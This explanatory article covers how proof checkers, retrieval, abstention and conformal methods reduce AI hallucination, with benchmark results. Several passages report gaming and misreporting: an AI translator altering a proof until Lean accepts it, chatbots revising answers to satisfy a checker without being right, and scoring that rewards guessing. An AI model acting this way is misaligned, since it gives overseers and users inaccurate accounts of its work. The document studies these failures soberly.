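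The generator in this case is a learned model with an open output space, and the proof checker prevents false theorems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 papers in an earlier release, from October 2026, because of a sign error, and that none of the three came with Lean code. Lean's kernel would reject a proof in which a wrong sign broke a step.

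The check guarantees nothing about work that doesn't go through it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave its model for the October release. About 156 of these results (42%) had a complete Lean certificate.

A kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean now includes several kernels, one of which comes with a proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

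### When the formal statement is the wrong one

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one someone meant to prove. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which Lean defines to include 0. The formal statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This particular mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove the false statement.

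A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes "p + q equals n" as "(p + q) − n equals 0". These mean the same thing in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 6 − 20 equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy the condition for n = 20 and for every other even number from 6 upward.

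Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a misleading statement of this kind, and all six kernels tested accepted its proof. This was the correct result, because the formal statement is true. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 even numbers and found that 3 and 3 add up to only one of them, 6. The proof doesn't support the Goldbach conjecture, so it would be false to claim that Lean had verified a proof of the conjecture.

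The usual safeguard is for a person to read the formal statement, which is normally much shorter than the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that readers of one release have twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages. According to Xena, a Lean expert can usually do this easily, but not when the statement needs concepts missing from the shared library. For example, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently depends on more than 10,000 extra lines of code.

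Readers also need to check which result the code covers. By Xena's count, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Similarly, GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. One counterexample disproves the conjecture, but OpenAI's papers also state a separate theorem, that there are infinitely many.

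Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that the Lean version of an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but the written argument may contain a mistake. They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because the text can be ambiguous. That result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from checking one short statement.

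### Checking ordinary prose against formal rules

Company policies are written in ordinary language, but many of their sentences work like logical rules. Amazon offers a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against such a policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the procedure:

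1. A language model translates the policy into a set of logical rules, M, which experts can correct.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, language models produce three separate translations of the exchange into premises, P, and a conclusion, C.
3. If the translations differ in meaning, the service reports that the text is ambiguous.
4. If they agree, a program called a solver determines whether C must be true whenever M and P are. Only then does the service label the answer "valid".

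In their example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. The final expense is taxed at 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
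|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| After replacing $15 in cash with $9 of credits | – | $32.13 |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The chatbot's answer is correct for someone who doesn't use credits and wrong for someone who does. The service therefore labels it "satisfiable", meaning the rules allow it but don't imply it. Two Claude models from 2025 judged the same answer valid. The solver requires a conclusion to hold in every case the rules allow, which resembles the standard for "certain answers" in an incomplete database.

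An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers about policy documents, of which 377 were valid. They made most of the others by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition. They ran each case three times, for 1,689 decisions in total, and nobody corrected the logical rules by hand. For comparison, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the answers directly and tested LINC, another system that translates text into logic.

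| Method | False approvals | Share of valid answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations | 10 | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 27 | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35 | 35.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 49 | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| LINC | 1 | 6.6% | 1.3% |

An and colleagues describe the first result as 99.4% "soundness", meaning that only 10 of all 1,689 decisions were false approvals. Soundness in logic allows no exceptions, whereas a service that approved nothing would score 100% on their measure, which they acknowledge rewards abstention. The last column is more useful to someone reading an approved answer. Amazon's service was wrong in 5.6% of its approvals, an error rate only slightly lower than that of Claude, which approved two to four times as many of the valid answers.

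The solver's reasoning is exact, so the mistakes probably come mainly from translation. In an example from An and colleagues, an airline's refund policy begins with the rule that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned the opening sentence into a rule without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly said that a passenger who had been refused boarding was owed a refund, the service reported that the case was impossible, because two of its rules contradicted each other.

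After experts spent several hours correcting the rules for this policy, false approvals in a test of 62 answers fell from two to none, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. Only 18 of the answers should have been rejected, so the true rate of false approvals among such answers could still be as high as about 15%. Some problems were in the policy itself. For instance, it offers a refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim one.

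Ambiguity is also common in tests of translation into logic. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) removed 48.43% of the data from several collections of sentences paired with temporal logic formulas, after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. For driving laws, the main limitation was that the vocabulary available for the formulas lacked some terms. MYCIN similarly had no variable for death.

Explanations from Amazon's service can help a chatbot improve its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers labelled valid from 9% to 46%. Repeated revision could also lead a chatbot to satisfy the checker without being right. In a test with 14 questions that the source documents don't answer, Amazon's service approved an answer to one question after up to ten rounds, while four methods that used language models as judges each approved answers to between nine and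 all 14.

### Which subjects have a checker

Mathematics has proof checkers because mathematicians can state in advance what a sentence means and what would prove it. Arithmetic, chess moves and computer programs with a formal specification can be checked for the same reason. An airline's timetable or a refund policy can also serve as a standard, because the company that writes it largely decides what is true, such as whether Flight 203 goes to Vancouver.

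Biography has no authority comparable to a proof checker. A database might confirm the date in the sentence "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891 because the university in Warsaw did not admit women," but a missing record would not show that the date was wrong. The reason for her move is harder to check. Historians would support it with letters, memoirs and university regulations, which can make an explanation convincing but don't prove it by fixed rules.

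News is also hard to check because events happen before anyone records them, and early reports may conflict. Earthquakes are an exception because instruments record them within minutes, but instruments can't record why a government resigned. Even a good record usually covers only part of a claim. A library catalogue can show that a cited history book exists and who wrote it, but not whether the book supports the sentence that cites it.

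## What grounding answers in retrieved documents recovers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents that seem relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Lewis and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Chatbots that search the web use a version of it, as do many companies' assistants for internal documents.

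### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep part of a deposit to pay for repainting, and the system has a database of a county court's decisions. A typical system works as follows:

1. **Index.** In advance, a program cuts every decision into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers.
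2. **Search.** The program computes an embedding for the question and finds the passages with the closest embeddings. Many systems also look for matching words.
3. **Selection.** A slower and more accurate model often reorders the results and keeps the best few.
4. **Prompt.** The program gives the language model these passages along with the question and tells it to answer only from them.
5. **Answer.** The model writes its answer one token at a time, as usual.
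6. **Citation.** The model, or a separate program, links sentences in the answer to passages.

Many newer systems let the model write its own search queries and search more than once. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same web search tool for *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests from Google. Each model averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question.

Two of these steps, retrieval and generation, are less strict than their equivalents in a database. A database query returns only the rows that match it, while an embedding search returns the closest passages even if none is relevant, much as a classifier with no "airplane" label might label an airplane "cat". The model can also still write a legal rule that no court has stated, even when it is instructed to use only the retrieved passages.

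### Five conditions for a true answer

The passages lead to a true answer only if five conditions are met. The table gives each condition a made-up rate, which applies only to questions that have met the conditions above it.

| Condition | Rate | Questions that have met every condition so far |
|---|---|---|
| The index contains a document with the answer | 95% | 95% |
| The search finds it | 90% | 86% |
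| The selected passages are sufficient to answer the question | 90% | 77% |
| What they state is true | 97% | 75% |
| The model follows them faithfully | 95% | 71% |

Every rate is at least 90%, yet 29% of questions fail at some step. Not all of these get a false answer, because the model may abstain or already know the answer from training. For 95% of questions to pass every step, each rate would have to be about 99%.

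Questions that need several documents are harder. One question in Cheng and colleagues' search test asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. If a search finds each boxer's birth year 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three only 73% of the time.

In the tenant's case, the court may never have published the relevant decision, or the search may return passages about painting contractors. A passage may give the rule for shops but not for homes. A higher court may have overruled the decision, or the model may overlook the word "not" in a passage. Only some of these failures lead to fabrication. For example, if the passages cover only shops, the model may make up a false rule for homes.

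### Why unfaithful answers are avoidable in principle

Kalai and Vempala give a reason for optimism about the last condition. Their lower bound on hallucination applies to facts whose truth a model can't determine from its training data. When a task is limited to a given source, a program that can detect mistakes by comparing drafts with that source can discard the bad ones. They therefore see no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur, and they note that OpenAI had reported reducing these errors more than it reduced errors about the world at large.

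The argument depends on a reliable way to check validity. Lean's kernel does this for proofs, but no comparable program can tell whether a paraphrase follows from a 50-page contract, so in practice the check is usually another language model.

### How faithfully models follow a document

FACTS Grounding, one of the tests in Cheng and colleagues' suite, measures faithfulness directly. Each task contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The subjects include finance, medicine and law. The people who wrote the tasks avoided requests that need creativity, expert knowledge or mathematics, so most of the difficulty lies in reading and reporting accurately.

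Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge the responses. A response fails if any informative claim lacks support in the document or request. Because a model could otherwise score well by stating almost nothing, the judges also fail responses that are too vague to be useful, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" in reply to a question about why revenue fell.

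The table compares some of the scores with those on another test in the suite, in which models must answer factual questions from memory.

| Model | Following a document | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
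| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Knowing more doesn't make a model follow documents more faithfully. Gemini 3 Pro answered many more questions from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored lower on following a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash knew much less than GPT-5 but followed documents about equally well. The top score for following documents had risen only slightly by March 2026, when GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest. Developers have released stronger models since then.

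A single unfaithful claim fails the whole response, so a score of 69% doesn't mean that 31% of claims are unfaithful. If a response contains 20 claims and each independently has a 98.2% chance of being faithful, all 20 will be faithful about 69% of the time.

The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 responses. The published precision and recall imply that the human raters accepted 252 responses and rejected 68, and that the judges did as follows:

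| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful responses accepted (of 252) | 210 | 183 |
| Unfaithful responses rejected (of 68) | 33 | 46 |
| Share of accepted responses that were unfaithful | 14% | 11% |

If Kalai and Vempala's filter discarded every response that GPT-5 rejected, the share of unfaithful responses would fall from 21% to 11%. It would also reduce coverage, because 69 faithful responses would be discarded. The filter does not guarantee that any single response it keeps is faithful.

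The judges' mistakes also distort the scores. If these error rates applied to every model, a perfectly faithful model would score only about 78%, and a completely unfaithful one about 42%. But o4-mini scored 29.3%, so either the error rates vary between models or the judges failed many of its responses as unhelpful. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a given model is unfaithful.

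Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a separate leaderboard on which models summarize articles. It keeps the articles private to make it harder for developers to train models on them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's work, reports that models still add unsupported information or contradict their sources even when given relevant documents. The paper also describes FaithJudge, a method meant to improve the judging of models' answers by giving the language model that judges them examples of hallucinations people have already marked.

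### When the passages don't contain the answer

FACTS Grounding supplies a document that can answer the request, but a real search often doesn't find one. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish these situations by calling retrieved text sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definitive answer. A rater can judge this from the question and the text, without knowing the correct answer. The best automatic rater they tested agreed with human experts about 93% of the time.

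They then compared models on questions with sufficient and insufficient text, using three existing question sets, two of which require combining facts from several documents. The larger models, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well when the text was sufficient. When it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models often made mistakes or abstained even when the text was sufficient.

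Gemma, one of the smaller models, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no retrieved text and 66.1% incorrectly with insufficient text. Without documents, it often abstained. Passages that were on topic but didn't contain the answer seem to have made it more likely to respond. Retrieval can therefore increase fabrication if nothing checks whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question.

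Insufficient text can still help a model by filling a gap in what it already knows, so discarding that text would lose some correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence to decide when it should abstain. This raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions the models still answered. All of these models are old now, and newer ones may abstain more readily.

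### Legal research tools sold as reliable

Law looks like a good subject for retrieval because courts publish their decisions and lawyers already cite them. LexisNexis advertised its tool as providing "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote 202 legal questions and registered their plan before the test so they couldn't adjust the method to suit the results. Some questions were about general legal research, a particular jurisdiction or period, or simple facts, and others contained a false premise.

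They graded each response by hand. An accurate response was correct and cited sources that supported it. An incomplete one declined to answer or lacked supporting citations. A hallucinated one contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
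| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | over 60% | 17% |

GPT-4, a general model without access to a legal database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. Retrieval helped, but each of the three tools still hallucinated on at least one in six questions. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's rate mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. Among complete responses, about 21% of those from Lexis+ AI contained hallucinations, compared with nearly half of those from Ask Practical Law AI.

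Different conditions fail in these examples. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that it described correctly but that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Westlaw's tool made up a statement and attributed it to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. Justice Ginsburg joined the majority in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that legalized same-sex marriage across the United States, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's premise that she had dissented.

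A tool could meet LexisNexis's advertised standard in a narrow sense and still mislead. If every link opens a real decision, no citation is invented, which is also all that a list of existing titles guarantees. The decision may still not support the sentence that cites it, or may no longer be good law. The tests took place in 2024, so the percentages don't describe current versions of the tools, but links to real decisions still have this limitation.

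### Do citations support the claims attached to them?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined this question on a larger scale in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. Their program, SourceCheckup, prompts a language model to answer a medical question with sources, then splits the answer into separate statements. It downloads each cited page and uses another language model to check whether the page supports the statement. SourceCheckup's results matched the consensus of a group of doctors about 88% of the time.

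Researchers tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, about 50% to 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but its sources failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its responses had at least one such statement.

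These two figures suggest that unsupported statements are concentrated in some responses. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time, rather than about half the time. The search probably returned good sources for some responses and poor ones for others.

A statement can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. For example, a model may have learned in training that a drug causes drowsiness, but cite a page that doesn't mention drowsiness. The wrong citation still matters because it encourages readers to trust the statement without checking. Citations do help readers who check, because comparing one claim with one page is much easier than searching for evidence from scratch, and the page shows whether the model had any support for the claim.

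### When a search finds nothing

A single decision can justify the answer "Yes, a court has allowed this," but not "No such case exists," which is a claim about every decision, including those the system didn't retrieve.

Suppose a lawyer asks whether any court in a county has ever let a landlord charge for repainting after a ten-year tenancy. The system finds nothing relevant. Let c be the share of the county's decisions that the database holds, and r the chance that the search finds a relevant decision if the database holds it. Suppose too that, before the search, there was a 50% chance that exactly one such case existed, and otherwise none did. After the failed search, the chance that the case exists is

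(1 − cr) / (2 − cr)

| Decisions in the database (c) | Chance that the search finds a case it holds (r) | Chance that "no such case exists" is false |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 22% |
| 80% | 100% | 17% |
| 100% | 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The negative answer is certain only in the last row. To justify a flat "no", retrieval needs both the complete database that the closed-world assumption requires and a search that misses nothing. A similarity search can miss an indexed decision worded differently from the query, so it doesn't justify a flat "no" even when the collection of decisions is complete.

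Both requirements are easier to meet for a narrow question. If the court's clerk certifies that the database contains every decision since 2010, the system can treat its records for those years as complete, as some knowledge bases do. If the lawyer has a docket number, the system can look it up exactly instead of searching by similarity. For the broader question about repainting, the system can report that it found no such case in the decisions it searched and give the years they cover, a statement that is true in every row of the table.

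The lawyers fined $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* had cited an invented decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Failing to find it in a database would have been a strong warning but not proof, since databases omit some decisions. But the citation also gave a volume, a page and a docket number, which allowed a conclusive check because each volume and each court's docket is a complete record of its own cases. The judge found a different decision at that place in the volume, and the docket number belonged to another case.

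No one can certify that the web contains no record of something. Search engines index only part of it, many records were never put online, and a chatbot typically reads only a few of the results. When a chatbot searches the web and replies that a person never published a book or that a drug has no known interactions, the failed search is some evidence for the answer but doesn't establish it. The evidence is strongest for things that would have left many traces. For example, if a president had resigned yesterday, almost any search would show it.

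### How far search lowers error rates

The clearest way to measure the effect of search is to give the same model the same questions with and without it. Cheng and colleagues did something close to this when they built their search test by removing every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer correctly without search. With search, the same model correctly answered 60.0% of the 1,884 questions that remained. Most of this gain probably comes from search, but part of it comes from the selection, because on a second attempt the model might have answered some of these questions correctly without search.

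Earlier models gained much less. The test includes 932 questions that identify a person or thing indirectly, such as by asking about "Yoko Ono's spouse" instead of John Lennon. Before the final selection, Gemini models available at the time scored 30% on such questions without search and 38% with it. Access to documents isn't enough for these questions because a model has to break each one into steps and search for the answer to each step.

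On the final set, the published accuracy and abstention rates give the following results with search:

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.9% | 22.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6% | 3.7% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 21.5% | 18.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro found the most answers, but Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5 mini gave fewer wrong ones because they abstained more. GPT-4.1 almost never abstained and was wrong nearly a third of the time. Comparing these scores with scores for answers from memory wouldn't isolate the effect of search, because the two tests use different questions.

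The test also leaves out searches that can't succeed. Three people confirmed that each question has one correct answer that is unlikely to change within five years. Users ask many questions without such an answer, and for those a model has to recognize that the search has failed.

Kalai and colleagues argue that any language model, including one with retrieval, has an incentive to guess on tests that give no credit for abstaining. If a search produces no confident answer, a guess may still earn a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They add that search may not help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* makes a similar point about questions that remain unanswerable however good search becomes, such as a person's birthday when it isn't listed anywhere.

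## What abstention recovers

When neither training nor search has given a model the answer to a question, it can avoid a likely error only by abstaining. But a model that always abstains is useless, so designers need a rule for when a model should answer, and a way to estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

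p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind in 1970 for classifiers that could reject an input instead of labelling it. If a correct answer scores one point and an error loses one, the system should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of nine raises it to 90%. If there is no penalty, the system should always guess. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1/365 chance of being right, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 1/364 of a point.

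A grader can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that giving zero points for errors and L/(1 + L) of a point for abstentions is equivalent to deducting L points for each error. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, answering has a higher expected score only when the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right.

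The right value of L depends on the use. As Kalai and colleagues note, making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

A higher threshold reduces coverage as well as errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with accurate confidence levels of 95% on 40 of them, 80% on 20, 60% on 20 and 10% on the last 20.

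| Cost of an error | Threshold | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 68 | 32 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 66 | 14 | 18% |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% |
| 9 | 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% |

Raising the threshold from 0% to 50% avoids 18 errors and loses only two right answers, while raising it from 75% to 90% avoids four errors and loses 16 right answers. Two errors remain at 90% because the model is never completely certain.

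The table is valid only if the model's confidence is accurate. If the 40 answers with 95% confidence were right only 70% of the time, the last row would contain 12 errors instead of two. Many chatbots are overconfident in this way after post-training, so developers can't apply Chow's rule directly to the confidence scores a model produces.

### Where a confidence estimate comes from

The probability a language model gives to an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it measures confidence in one wording, and a fact can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France might give "Paris" a probability of 40%, "It's Paris" 35% and "The capital is Paris" 20%. Each probability is low, but they add up to 95% for the same answer.

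One way around this is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of a one-word reply. Another is to ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is true. Both methods rely on the model's assessment of its own answer, which is imperfect.

Farquhar and colleagues deal with paraphrase by measuring semantic entropy. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

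1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Find the share pᵢ of answers in each group and compute −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If all of a model's answers to a question mean the same thing, their entropy is 0. If nine out of ten mean "Paris" and one means "Lyon", it is 0.33. If the model gives ten different birthdays in ten attempts, it is 2.30. A system can abstain whenever the entropy exceeds a chosen limit.

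Semantic entropy detects arbitrary answers but misses a falsehood that the model has learned well and repeats every time, because the entropy is then 0. The method also multiplies the computation needed for each question, because the model has to answer it several times.

A developer with access to a model's internal activations can check them for signs that a subject is unfamiliar to the model. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of internal features pushes the model toward replying that it can't answer, but other features suppress that default when the prompt contains a familiar name. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for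 familiar names, the model consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people had written. Its training had covered Karpathy enough to suppress the refusal but not enough to answer the question. A similar failure may explain the invented titles for Kalai's dissertation, since Kalai's name appears on many papers, but Anthropic studied only its own model.

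### Deleting claims until an answer is probably true

A score can be useful even if it isn't a true probability, as long as higher scores tend to go with true claims. Developers can then use labelled examples to choose a cutoff score. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the cutoff with a guaranteed error rate. For a classifier, it returns a set of labels, such as "cat or dog", that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

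A list of every text that might be right would be too long to use. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid writing one by treating a vague statement as a stand-in for all the specific statements that imply it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers every farm and town in Kentucky, including the farm near Hodgenville where he was in fact born. Making an answer less specific therefore has the same effect as making the set larger. In practice, the method makes answers less specific by deleting claims:

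1. A developer collects n questions like those that users will ask and has the model answer them.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, and a scoring method gives every claim a confidence score.
3. People label each claim true or false.
4. For each answer, a program finds the lowest safe cutoff, meaning the lowest score at which deleting every claim below it leaves nothing false.
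5. The program sorts these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the error rate that the developer will accept.
6. When a user asks a new question, the program deletes every claim in the answer that scores below this cutoff. A language model joins the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose a developer has labelled nine biographies and accepts an error rate of 20%. The lowest safe cutoffs, in order, are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the program uses the eighth, 0.7. A new biography also has a lowest safe cutoff, but it is unknown. If all ten biographies come from the same source in no particular order, the new one's cutoff is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 8-in-10 chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case a cutoff of 0.7 removes all the new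 biography's false claims.

The general theorem is

1 − α ≤ P(no false claim remains) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The guarantee requires the labelled examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 examples is equally likely. It also assumes that no two cutoffs tie and that joining the claims into a text neither adds nor removes any. α must be at least 1/(n + 1), so a developer who wants a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 labelled answers.

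The theorem's guarantee does not depend on the quality of the scores, but with random scores the program would have to delete far more to achieve it. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims.

### What the guarantee promises, and what it costs

The 80% guarantee is an average over new questions and over possible choices of labelled answers, so the chance that a particular answer is right may be higher or lower. Mohri and Hashimoto's tests used 25 labelled answers at a time, and the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random selections. Using more labelled answers would reduce this variation.

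The new questions must also resemble the labelled ones. If a developer sets the cutoff using biographies of politicians and users then ask about their own neighbours, the theorem no longer applies. A classifier's measured error rate depends on the same assumption.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers from GPT-4, using 50 questions of each kind. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd-workers' labels from earlier studies. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 write five alternative answers and counted how many contained the claim.

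| Task | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Questions that people typed into Google | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | about 75% | about 90% | about 10% |

In one of the biographies, GPT-4 had called Zamfir Ralli-Arbore a noted historian of medieval Moldavia and Wallachia and a member of the National Liberal Party. The filtered version is much less informative but is still an answer. It identifies him only as a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933.

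An average guarantee can also hide poor results on difficult subjects. If 80% of questions concern well-known people and the filtered answers to these are correct 95% of the time, the overall rate can reach 90% even if only 70% of the answers about obscure people are correct. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this pattern in biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia articles. The ordinary method met its target on average, but its reliability varied with how many readers an article had. Their own method, which adjusts the cutoff to the kind of question, was about equally reliable across articles because it kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

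No method can guarantee a chosen error rate for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data. Cherian and colleagues therefore guarantee it for groups that the developer picks in advance, such as areas of medicine. For the biographies, they also had to allow up to three false claims in each answer, because their scores separated true claims from false ones poorly.

On medical questions, a 90% guarantee that an answer contained no false claims left only 24% of claims on average with the scoring method of Mohri and Hashimoto. A learned combination of four scores raised this to 39%. In another test, the amount of text to keep was fixed and the guarantee varied. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee deleted nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. When the target was to keep at least 70% of the claims,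 the guarantees ranged from 50% to 85%, and the actual rates of correct answers closely matched the guarantees.

A reader may reasonably prefer a full answer honestly labeled "63%" to a fragment labeled "90%". But these percentages measure agreement with reference answers, most of which a language model wrote, and a language model also judged whether each claim agreed. The theorem guarantees only this judged agreement. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also allows a model to label the claims, so its guarantee is only as reliable as the model's labels.

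Deleting claims one at a time can break an answer when the claims depend on each other. If a program deletes the third step of a calculation, the fourth may no longer make sense. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by sampling whole answers from the part of the model's distribution where the answers' claims score well. It reports more useful answers than deletion at the same level of factuality, especially when the claims are strongly dependent.

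### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

All these methods reduce the number of questions a model answers correctly. Developers who judge models by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, therefore have a reason not to use them. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Their figures differ somewhat from the ones OpenAI had published earlier. The scores below are points per 100 questions.

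| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score if an error costs 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score if an error costs 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

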